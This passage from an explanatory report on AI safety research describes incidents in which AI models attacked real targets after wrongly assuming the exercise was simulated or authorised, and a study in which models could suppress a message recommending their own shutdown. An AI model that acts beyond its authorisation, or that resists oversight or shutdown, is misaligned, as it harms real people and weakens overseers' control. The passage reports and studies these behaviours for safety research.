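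- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise covered it, and almost never checked. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The research model habitually probed but misinterpreted the results. Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence but didn't do so reliably mid-task. Opus 4.7 didn't know whether it had permission. Finding out would often have changed its behaviour, so checking was worthwhile, but it seldom checked.

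An agent can reasonably have some doubt that realistic surroundings are real. In its first account of the incidents, in July, Anthropic pointed out that such exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing target isn't clear evidence of a real one. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is almost as likely in a simulation as outside one should hardly change an agent's belief about which it is in. But many weak clues can together be strong evidence, and by September Anthropic had concluded that its models' reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated.

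Another explanation is that Mythos 5 didn't care whether its surroundings were real, since a fact has no value to an agent if it can't change what the agent does. Mythos 5 sometimes noted that its next step would work either way, but it stopped when Anthropic gave it unambiguous proof, so the fact did matter to its choice. It may have needed near-certainty before it would stop. That would explain why it continued despite contrary evidence, but not why it read the evidence so differently from the copies that saw it in isolation.

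Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a similar pattern after a separate incident during AISI's testing. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A correct answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence that a model will act on the same knowledge during a task.

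These incidents are compatible with the 96% figure. A model that strongly expects to be tested will often be right during a test, but it will need a lot of evidence to change its mind when it isn't being tested. This is only a possible explanation, because the two findings come from different models in different settings. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training and found no single cause, though adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it.

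### How far incentives predict behaviour

If models were ideal planners, we could predict when they would misbehave from what they stood to gain. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested how well such predictions work. They gave 23 language models 11 scenarios in which the models could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the model down. They varied 12 features of each scenario independently and collected more than 600,000 responses.

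Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included whether the model's goal conflicted with people's, whether it faced replacement, and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about how independently to act. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well. The strategic features had no more influence on more capable models than on less capable ones, though there was some evidence that more capable models responded more strongly to goal conflicts.

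The experiment measured misbehaviour, not information gathering, and the division between strategic and non-strategic features was partly a matter of judgement. The behaviour was also so rare at first that the researchers had to change the scenarios to produce it. Still, a prediction based only on these models' incentives would have left out other influences about as large, including how the instructions told them to behave.
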